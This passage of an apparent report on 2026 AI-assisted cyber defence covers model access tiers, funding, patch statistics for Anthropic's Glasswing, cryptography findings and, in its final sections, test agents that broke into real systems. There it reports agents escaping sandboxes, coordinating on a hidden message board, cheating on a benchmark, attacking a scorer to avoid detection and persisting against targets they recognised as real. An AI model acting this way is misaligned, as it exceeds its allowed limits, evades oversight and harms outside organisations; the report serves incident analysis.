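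At first, OpenAI stressed broad access based on automated checks, while Anthropic picked a short list of partners. By October both offered a lightly vetted tier for ordinary defensive work and more strictly vetted tiers for building exploits. The main remaining difference is that Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Anthropic's top tier, Specialized. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier, according to CNA.

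### Who pays

Being allowed to use a model is little help to a water company that cannot afford it. OpenAI started with $10 million in API credits for using its models. The first recipients included Socket and Semgrep, both security companies.

The open letter mentioned "significant funding" without giving an amount. A week later, on 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion, starting in the United States, for groups such as water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. OpenAI aims for them to use the $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027.

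This promise is much easier to check than the letter because it has an amount and a date, but "$1 billion" could mean several things. In one place OpenAI describes the whole sum as subsidised access, and in another it says the sum includes training, technical support and partnerships. It also doesn't say whether it values the access at the price customers pay or at its own cost, which could be much lower. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval when OpenAI made the announcement. If they shared the sum equally, each would have $500,000 to use in six months, so OpenAI will probably have to recruit many new members, some of them with hardly any security staff.

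Anthropic's equivalent is smaller. In August it created the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits to help open-source developers fix flaws and to strengthen critical infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits are useful to a maintainer who wants to scan code, but they do not pay anyone to read the results.

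### When access fails

In August 2026, some approved defenders lost access to Daybreak Blue without warning. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user said they had had access for more than a month. OpenAI's support staff blamed a technical fault and told the user to apply again. The new check found the user ineligible, and support could not restore the old approval or change the result. Two others in the thread reported losing access in the same way.

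OpenAI later apologised and said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. This suggests that the fault had let in people who did not meet its rules. If so, OpenAI had reason to remove them, but it treated honest researchers badly by inviting them to reapply without telling them why they might fail. One possible reason is location, because OpenAI will not approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable, whatever the applicant's record.

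OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" in April. By November, OpenAI let some applicants try again, but its support staff still could not overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but it also makes mistakes almost impossible for applicants to correct. Anthropic says it expects to turn away some eligible people by mistake, and it lets them reapply after seven days.

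Letting in the wrong people is the more dangerous error, and there is less evidence about it. AI Law Wiki, a secondary source, mentions in passing that an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions, but it doesn't show what the group did or how it got in. Such a breach would not be surprising, because each of Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations has its own staff, contractors and passwords, which Anthropic controls only indirectly.

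Defenders can also lose access to a model when neither they nor the company has made a mistake. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The interruption to Mythos 5 was temporary, and by late August Anthropic was widening defenders' access to it. But a hospital that had built its security work around the model would have had to manage without it in the meantime. That is a good reason to keep a second model ready, possibly an open-weight one, since nobody else can switch it off once the hospital has downloaded it.

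### How long the head start lasts

AISI's finding in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks allows a rough estimate. Suppose that the lag stays the same and runs from a closed model's first release to outside users:

| Closed model | First release | Open-weight equivalent expected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
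| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | January to April 2027 |

The range for Astra fits the forecast by Peter Haigh of the NCSC that comparable open models will appear during 2027. Anthropic expected a somewhat longer lead for Mythos, predicting in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027). But that prediction was about when many companies would catch up, while defenders have to worry about the first model that anyone can download.

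Four months is just long enough for one standard disclosure period of 90 days plus a month for users to install the patch. Seven months allows two disclosure periods plus a month. Many patches arrive sooner, but the upstream patch gap may use up the time saved.

Defenders who join late have less time. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June had missed two months of the lead on Mythos Preview and had two to five months left. Each new closed model starts another lead, which gives them another chance but also requires them to search their code again.

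The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Attackers who get around a closed model's safeguards don't have to wait for an open one. But a criminal group needs expensive hardware to run a large open-weight model and time to learn to use it well. A company can also lengthen the lead by letting defenders use a model before its release. AISI's range describes only one moment, and a strong open release could suddenly shorten the lead.

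### Weaknesses in encryption

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic kept some findings even from most defenders. On 5 December they disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

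A maintainer can fix an image library by adding a missing check, but when the mathematical problem behind a cryptographic method turns out to be easier than people thought, users have to switch to a different method. The companies recommend post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. It uses different mathematics and, according to the companies, does not share these weaknesses.

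The companies reported the findings to the US government and consulted it about what to publish and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the weak cryptographic systems. Their statement mentions no report to any other government. The usual form of coordinated disclosure would not have worked, because almost every organisation in the world has to make the repair, and telling them all would mean telling the attackers too. The secrecy seems justified for now, but it prevents independent cryptographers from checking how serious the problem is.

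Officials and the companies both tried to calm people. Reuters reported that the White House said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had called for an immediate move to post-quantum methods in national security systems. Mint's *AI exposed weaknesses in internet encryption* reported that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, also urged other organisations to hurry. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the mixed messages unsettled the markets.

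The companies' plans may be more informative than their reassurances. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several years to replace their own encryption, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. American and British authorities have set a goal of the start of 2031, according to *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The two companies, which know the details, therefore plan to finish about three and a half years before that goal. Part of the gap is because they are attractive targets and can move faster than most. Still, an organisation that has planned around 2031 has good reason to review its schedule.

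Changing encryption later also can't protect everything. The NSA has said that America's adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it one day. A hospital that changes its encryption in 2028 will protect the records it sends after that, but not those copied in 2026.

### Should private companies choose?

The best argument for restricting access is that people outside the programme benefit too. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in a phone's browser, an automatic update protects users who have never heard of Glasswing. This works for common software but does little for a small hospital with a badly configured server, because no partner will ever examine that server. Restricted access therefore leaves out many of the organisations that would gain most from using the model themselves.

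In April, OpenAI itself objected to private gatekeeping, writing that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". According to AI Law Wiki, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called Anthropic's handling of Mythos "fear-based marketing" before OpenAI restricted a model of its own. Even with automated checks, OpenAI still decides centrally who gets access, because it writes the rules, selects the regions and approves the Red tier. In September it offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure. The offer is easy to defend, given the constant Russian attacks on Ukrainian hospitals and power systems. But it was a foreign-policy choice by a private company, and it is hard to see where a country that OpenAI turned down could appeal.

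Anthropic's reviews with the US government give the decision some public authority, but only that of the United States. A French power company that wants to test its grid with the least restricted models needs both an American company and the American government to agree. European governments may reasonably dislike that, especially after the June directive.

Someone has to choose who gets access, however, as long as the safeguards can't distinguish defenders from attackers. Giving everyone a model that completes 95% of advanced attack requests would be reckless while most criminals have nothing comparable. The case for restricting access weakens as open-weight models catch up, because restrictions then stop few attackers but still hinder honest researchers. It would make sense for companies to review each model's limits after about six months and loosen them if an equally capable open model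 exists. Rejected defenders could also appeal to a reviewer outside the company, who could see the reasons in confidence so that impostors don't learn how the checks work.

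## Has AI-assisted defence made software safer?

Defenders with access to the new models have found a very large number of flaws. Project Glasswing provides the best available evidence of how many have been repaired, because Anthropic publishes counts for each stage of its work on open-source software. By November 2026, Anthropic knew of several hundred flaws that had been repaired, while several thousand others it had reported were still awaiting repair. It is much harder to tell whether the repairs have stopped any attacks.

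### From candidates to patches

Anthropic published its first full count on 22 May 2026. By then, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 as real. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75.

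About 175 of the 530 reports went out unchecked because the maintainers had asked for raw findings, so the 530 are not simply a subset of the 1,587 confirmed flaws. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

The table adds the figures for all severities, which are the only ones to compare with the latest count, from 2 November.

| Stage | May, high or critical | May, all severities | November, all severities |
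|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) | – | 6,009 (94.2% of those checked) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 (14.2% of those reported) | 97 (6.1% of those reported) | 629 (12.4% of those reported) |

The patch rate for Anthropic's reports doubled, from 97 of 1,596 in May (6%) to 629 of 5,087 (12%). Comparing the later figure with the earlier 75 of 530 would wrongly suggest a slight fall, because those 530 were only the high and critical flaws. In May, maintainers had patched 14% of those but only 22 of the other 1,066 (about 2%), which suggests that they dealt with the serious flaws first.

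However, Anthropic's backlog of unreported candidates also grew, from 21,423 in May to 32,879 in November. Many of these may be duplicates or mistakes, but nobody knows how many, because the security firms had reviewed only 17% of all candidates. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone out after such a review. Maintainers already knew about some of the rest, and Anthropic says that limited capacity is holding up many others. Another 3,225 reports, nearly two-thirds of all reports sent, went to maintainers without the firms' review.

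Some of the flaws with published records were worth finding. One in Rocket.Chat, a messaging program for teams, let an outsider bypass the login and gain an administrator's powers. Others affected the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and the web server nginx, which all support a large part of the internet.

### Why one count gives 629 fixes and another 217

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, is much less favourable, counting only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher who has followed Glasswing since its launch, calls this "a staggering failure".

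Both counts come from Anthropic. The 629 is a total on its dashboard, and the 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed in its public ledger, which lists each flaw separately. At first an entry contains little more than a hash, a string of characters calculated from the report. Once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the company hasn't altered the text. For most of the 7,349 entries, the public cannot yet see which program has the flaw, although VulnCheck describes them all as "made public".

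The ledger and the dashboard agree almost exactly on how many flaws Anthropic has reported. The ledger has 5,083, excluding 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn entries and 193 flaws not yet reported, and the dashboard has 5,087. So about 412 flaws that the dashboard counts as patched seem to be listed in the ledger only as reported.

The waiting period after a patch probably explains part of this. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a flaw's details appear in the ledger only when its disclosure window closes, normally about 45 days after a patch. Anthropic may not mark the flaw as fixed until then. But in early September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard already showed 421 patches. All of those were more than 45 days old by 2 November, so the wait can account for at most the 208 patches added since early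 September, about half of the gap.

Slow record-keeping may account for the rest. The ledger went more than three months after its launch without a real update, and its count of fixes has always been lower than the dashboard's. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that the ledger showed 27 fixes when the dashboard showed 97. At another point, the ledger showed 202 and the dashboard 421.

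The choice of denominator changes the result even more than the choice of count:

| Count | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 629 patched (dashboard) | 5,087 reported flaws | 12.4% |
| 629 patched (dashboard) | 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| 217 marked fixed (ledger) | 5,083 reported flaws in the ledger | 4.3% |
| 217 marked fixed (ledger) | 7,349 ledger entries | 3.0% |
| 217 marked fixed (ledger) | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |

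Dividing patches by reports is the right way to judge what happens after disclosure, because maintainers cannot patch flaws they haven't heard of. Dividing patches by candidates is better for judging the whole programme, including Anthropic's own delays, though it counts every false alarm as a failure to patch.

The figure of 629 is probably closer to the truth, because VulnCheck itself found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, far more than 217, and software makers usually publish a CVE together with a patch. But outsiders can match only about a third of the 629 to ledger entries marked as fixed. VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November is true of the ledger, but the dashboard's count rose by 208.

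Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw it entered twice, and it counts a flaw that somebody else had already reported as withdrawn. Garrity also takes the increase as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them, but the definition doesn't support this. The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for his worry.

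His doubts about the 94.2% rate of confirmed findings are better founded. The rate counts flaws that maintainers already knew about and flaws they will probably never fix, so it measures whether the model described a real defect, not whether the report was useful. Maintainers also rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

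Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims. VulnCheck sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers use, and it gains customers if people believe that most vulnerabilities can wait. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a code scanner, so it profits from protecting customers against the kind of model it warns about, as The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries to* pointed out. Both sets of figures can be traced to published records, so these interests are more a reason to question how the companies describe their figures than to question the figures themselves.

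### The partners' 129,000 flaws

Glasswing's partners, which use the model on their own software, report far higher numbers. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic announced in October that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning found another 5,500, and more than 33,000 of the combined 134,500 were rated high or critical.

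The 129,000 flaws should not be added to the open-source figures. The number comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and there is no public list of the flaws. The partners presumably verified the flaws themselves, and two partners that use the same library could each count the same flaw. Anthropic expects the real total to be at least five times higher, or more than 600,000, because most partners are missing from the survey. That estimate depends on the missing partners being similar to those that answered, but a company that had found thousands of flaws may have been keener to reply than one that had found ten.

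More importantly, the announcement doesn't say how many patches were made. The partners probably patch at a better rate than open-source projects because they employ the people who fix the code. Mozilla, which has such a team, made 271 repairs to Firefox. Anthropic also reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. The largest gains in safety may well be in the partners' software, which outsiders are least able to check.

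Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* to being asked to trust the company. He found "something fishy about the data" in the May report and thought it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but not the totals. Each partner could say how many flaws it had confirmed, how many it had patched, and how many of those patches had reached users, without telling attackers where to look.

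In October 2025, Google credited CodeMender with 72 fixes, but did not give the number of reported flaws that remained open. OpenAI's 92% for Aardvark is a detection rate on test programs. Neither figure can be converted into a patch rate to compare with Glasswing's 12.4%, so they do not show whether Google or OpenAI has done better or worse than Anthropic.

### What the reports cost maintainers

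In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) describes how OSS Scanner's unreviewed reports affected curl, a widely used program he maintains for transferring data over the internet. The project joined OSS Scanner at the end of October. Early on 5 November it received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic's analysis rated one medium severity and 44 low. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs.

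By 9 November, VulnCheck counted 34 of the 45 reports as public. The curl team had rejected 19 of these as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. It rejected 76% of the 25 it assessed, which meant checking about four reports for each vulnerability it confirmed. Results were similar for an earlier batch of five reported flaws from Mythos Preview, of which one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

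These results look very different from Anthropic's test before launch, in which only one of 97 findings was wrong. But that sample contained only findings rated high or critical, from 48 projects, while curl's were nearly all low. Low-severity findings are closer to the line between a vulnerability and a harmless bug, which projects draw in different places. Under the rules in Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), curl treats a report with no security risk, or a negligible one, as "just a bug", so some of the 19 may still be bugs worth fixing. Anthropic warned that the scanner can overrate severity or misidentify what a project is meant to protect against, according to Help Net Security. Maintainers can reduce such errors by specifying which inputs are untrusted and how findings should be rated.

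Stenberg doesn't complain about the 45 reports, which his project had asked for. Each came with a way to reproduce the problem and often a suggested patch. He also thinks other people with capable models would probably have found and separately reported the same flaws if Anthropic hadn't. One organised batch is easier to handle than 45 emails from strangers. The burden on curl therefore comes as much from the spread of capable models as from Anthropic's decision to offer a scanner.

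In October curl began to handle all low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, partly to manage the workload. Anyone can now read these reports in the project's issue tracker and help assess them. This gives up the secrecy of coordinated disclosure for these flaws, so attackers can read the reports too. The trade seems reasonable for a project whose developers get more reports than they have time to handle, though attackers can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

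Anthropic is working with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process reports. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund will support patching, tools that automate scanning and repair, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack, according to TNW (2026). The designs may help maintainers most in the long run, since they remove the need to keep fixing the same kind of mistake.

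### Anthropic's explanations, six months later

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days allowed for a fix, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the people who fix open-source software were already overloaded.

The first reason, the 90-day window, was fair in May, but the 1,596 flaws reported by then were more than five months old on 2 November. Even if each of the 629 known patches had fixed one of them, 967 of those flaws, or 61%, would still have had no known patch. The true share may differ because Anthropic has since struck out many reports as duplicates, but the window can no longer explain most of the gap.

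Silent patches exist, and Anthropic uses Claude to search for them, but nobody knows how many it misses. Overload is the explanation with the most evidence. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, or 71%, so most of them were reading the reports, but many had still not produced a fix. Google once said that software makers fixed 97.7% of flaws within 90 days, but those flaws came mostly from a small team of human researchers who sent far fewer reports.

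Anthropic has also run short of reviewers. By early October it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). OSS Scanner eases that shortage, but it cannot give maintainers more time.

In November, Anthropic decided to give maintainers less time to fix flaws before disclosing them. Under *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it will disclose flaws reported from 1 January 2027 after 30 days if they are high or critical severity, and after 45 days otherwise. It will publish technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. Unreviewed findings remain exempt, and Anthropic will agree on longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as the programs that run power stations.

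Anthropic argues that flaws no longer stay secret for long, because when one model can find a flaw, another increasingly can too. It reports that it already sees more such rediscoveries, though it gives no rate. If an attacker is likely to find a flaw within a month, waiting 90 days to disclose it leaves users exposed without warning. Google's Project Zero has reached a similar conclusion but is moving more slowly. It will cut its own disclosure period to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

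The danger is that a tired volunteer who could not write a patch in 90 days will not manage it in 30, and publication will then reveal the flaw to attackers who had not found it. The two-week average for patching serious flaws does not show that 30 days is enough, because it can include only flaws already patched and so leaves out the slow cases, which a deadline affects most.

Anthropic has been reluctant to enforce even the old deadline. In the same announcement, it said that some serious flaws had passed 90 days without publication and that it had given their maintainers another 30 days. Delaying publication to spare users was probably right in many of these cases, but it suggests that the new deadlines will be hard to keep unless Anthropic sends fewer reports or maintainers get more help. Anthropic promises to agree on a sustainable pace before it sends any project a large batch.

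### Have the patches prevented attacks?

VulnCheck compared the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic with its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and found two matches (0.45%). One was a flaw in Ghost, a publishing program, that let a stranger read a website's database. Garrity concludes that the flaws are of little use to attackers and that the evidence doesn't support the "danger narrative" around Mythos.

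The figure fits that reading, but it would also fit a great success. If defenders found serious flaws first and users installed the patches in time, attackers would rarely be able to exploit those flaws. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on how often attackers exploit other CVEs of similar severity in similar programs, and on whether users of the affected programs had updated. The 442 CVEs are about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in the year up to VulnCheck's count, so even preventing all exploitation of them could make little difference to the total number of attacks.

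The count also leaves out the flaws that pose the greatest risk. VulnCheck can match a vulnerability with an attack only if the vulnerability has a public record. About 4,460 of the flaws Anthropic has reported have no known patch, and most of them have no public details. The count of two would not include an attack that secretly used one of these flaws, or any attack that nobody noticed.

Patches can help attackers for a while. A published patch shows which lines of code were wrong, and an attacker can work backwards from it to an exploit that succeeds against anyone who hasn't updated. Models make this quicker. In OpenAI's tests, even the ordinary GPT-5.5 reproduced known flaws in more than 80% of cases. Attackers are also building tools for this purpose. On 16 November, Google's threat researchers reported an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent, designed to study vulnerabilities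 and build exploits for them. Defenders are much slower, typically taking three months to patch exploited vulnerabilities, according to Moody's research that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. If attackers need only days to build an exploit and their targets take months to update, publishing more patches may increase the number of successful attacks in the short run, even though each patch is worth having.

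Attackers can also switch to another flaw. Suppose an attacker knows three randomly chosen flaws that Anthropic has reported, and any one of them would let the attacker into a company's network. If maintainers have patched 12.4% of the reported flaws and the company installs every patch, the chance that all three are patched is 0.124 × 0.124 × 0.124, or about 0.2%. If maintainers had patched 90%, it would be about 73%. The real chance is probably higher than 0.2%, because maintainers tend to fix the worst flaws first. But the example shows why hundreds of patches can do little for a particular company until most of the other flaws are patched too. Even then, an attacker might trick an employee into giving up a password.

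The value of each patch depends heavily on rediscovery, the chance that someone else would have found the same flaw. Repairing the missing check in the image library prevented no attack if nobody else would ever have found it, but it may have protected several million phones if a criminal with an open-weight model would have found it in the spring. Anthropic's claim that rediscovery is rising therefore strengthens the case for Glasswing but also makes its backlog more worrying. A published rediscovery rate would be more informative than another total of candidate flaws. Anthropic could estimate one from its own records by counting how many of the flaws in its queue other people reported first.

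Counting intrusions would come closer to measuring safety, but the total alone could mislead. Attackers are getting access to the models that find flaws for defenders in the same months, and the models help with much besides finding flaws. A hospital might therefore suffer more break-ins in 2027 than in 2026 even if Glasswing's patches had prevented several. A fairer comparison would follow similar open-source projects that joined OSS Scanner at different times, and count how often attackers exploited each project's software before and after it joined. Attackers rarely exploit any one program, so this would take many projects and probably several years.

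## What did the 2026 breaches by AI companies' own agents reveal?

Defenders rarely learn exactly who attacked them and why. Hugging Face did in July 2026, because the intruders were OpenAI's agents and OpenAI had records of their messages and reasoning. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had protected their tests less carefully than the products they sold. They disclosed the breaches soon after they understood what had happened, but working that out took OpenAI nine days and Anthropic, in one case, more than six months.

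### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a flawed program and must build an exploit that retrieves a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products because they would have hidden what the models could do. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

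Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert.

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert about the message board. On-call staff decide that the test can continue.
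- **5 July:** The security team opens an incident after the agents' activity knocks out a shared internal service. It repairs the service, which also wipes the message board, and testing resumes.
- **8 July:** Agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks set up a new message board and get back onto the internet.
- **9 July:** One agent takes over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.
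- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems and spread through them, until Hugging Face cuts them off.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose model was responsible.
- **19 July:** An alert about OpenAI's own network leads the company to start stopping the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents with the breach.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.
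- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, publish theirs.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the models and datasets the company hosts for the public. Hugging Face had caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. OpenAI was still unaware of its role on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

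The agents also attacked OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July they gradually gained access to its research infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools. OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. The team did detect it on OpenAI's own network, but only eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's network.

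### Why the agents attacked, and how far outsiders could check

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that might have stopped and reported a broken task looked for ways to cheat instead.

OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood, found that the agents could already produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, because they feared it would detect that they had cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack did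 not help them.

About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others refused to take part. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded agents in one earlier training run for getting results by unintended means, which may have taught the model to behave this way.

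The METR report is good evidence about the agents. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied some 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. But the investigators had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

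The report is much weaker evidence about OpenAI itself. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators covered and could remove non-public information. It also excluded from the report its own investigation, the later attack on its infrastructure and its planned repairs. The account of which employees saw the warnings, and why they let the tests continue, therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Forlini also noticed that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents, which could help show whether it had clearly told them what was off limits.

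To investigate thoroughly, METR wants to run the models itself, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder.

### Anthropic's break-ins

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. All six were in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic's instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular.

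In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed the package, including one at a security company, where Claude used stolen credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

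Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because Claude had repeatedly said that it thought it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that claim in a later assessment, after testing how the models behaved when it changed the evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the researchers made that evidence clearer, and stopped only when it was unmistakable. The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, may have been luck, because the model usually continued when the researchers reran the same situation. Anthropic also reported in the assessment that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records, a detail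 missing from its July account.

In a fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems during another of Irregular's tests. The July review missed this incident because it did not include all the tests with internet access. Anthropic found the missing records in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software and then Claude to narrow them down, and found no other case as serious.

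Axios reported that Meta had also admitted its models hacked real systems during tests before release. The UK AI Security Institute's incident in July involved Mythos 5, but unlike in Anthropic's own cases, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester knew | When the public knew | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Breach on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face found the breach; OpenAI traced it to its agents |
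| Claude at three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's case |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | January 2026 | August 2026 or soon after | September 2026 | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR |
| Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test | July 2026 | By early August | 4 August | The institute's security team |

Both companies told the public fairly quickly once they knew about the breaches, with OpenAI taking one day and Anthropic taking six for its first three cases. Most of the delay came before they knew, when nobody was watching the tests closely enough to see a break-in. For the affected organisations, the lack of close monitoring was the more serious failure, because they could not change stolen passwords or warn their users about a breach that neither they nor the tester had noticed.

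### Which promises covered this?

Before the breaches, the companies had promised far more about theft and misuse than about their own agents. Their two security promises of 2023 were to protect model weights and to reward people who reported flaws. A company could have kept both and still had its agents break into Hugging Face, since nobody is known to have stolen any weights in these incidents. The companies had also promised in 2023 to run the kind of tests that went wrong.

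The attack on OpenAI's own network comes closer to falling under the 2023 promise about insider threats, because an agent with administrator access can do much of what a corrupt employee can. But the promise was written with people in mind, so it is hard to say that OpenAI broke it.

The risk limits that companies set under the Seoul commitments might cover a model that breaks out of a test, depending on how each company wrote them. But OpenAI had not yet rated any model "Critical" for cyber capability, so its framework probably required no extra safeguards for the models in July's tests.

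In its April 2026 action plan, OpenAI promised to preserve "visibility and control" once models were in use. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so the promise did not strictly apply. Anthropic's public roadmap is better because it separates theft and misuse from harm that models cause on their own. Anthropic aims to ensure that its models "do not autonomously cause harm", which describes the failure exactly. However, this is a research goal, which is much weaker than a promise to isolate every test and check the isolation before running it.

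Neither of the joint pledges in force at the time set a deadline for telling a victim about a breach. The promise to prevent unintended hacking came only in September, with the White House accord.

The companies' security work had the same gap. In April, well before the disclosures, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of accounts that could reach model weights and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work had overlooked tests, especially those that outside companies ran. OpenAI had built monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on the tests that led to the breach.

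### What the companies changed

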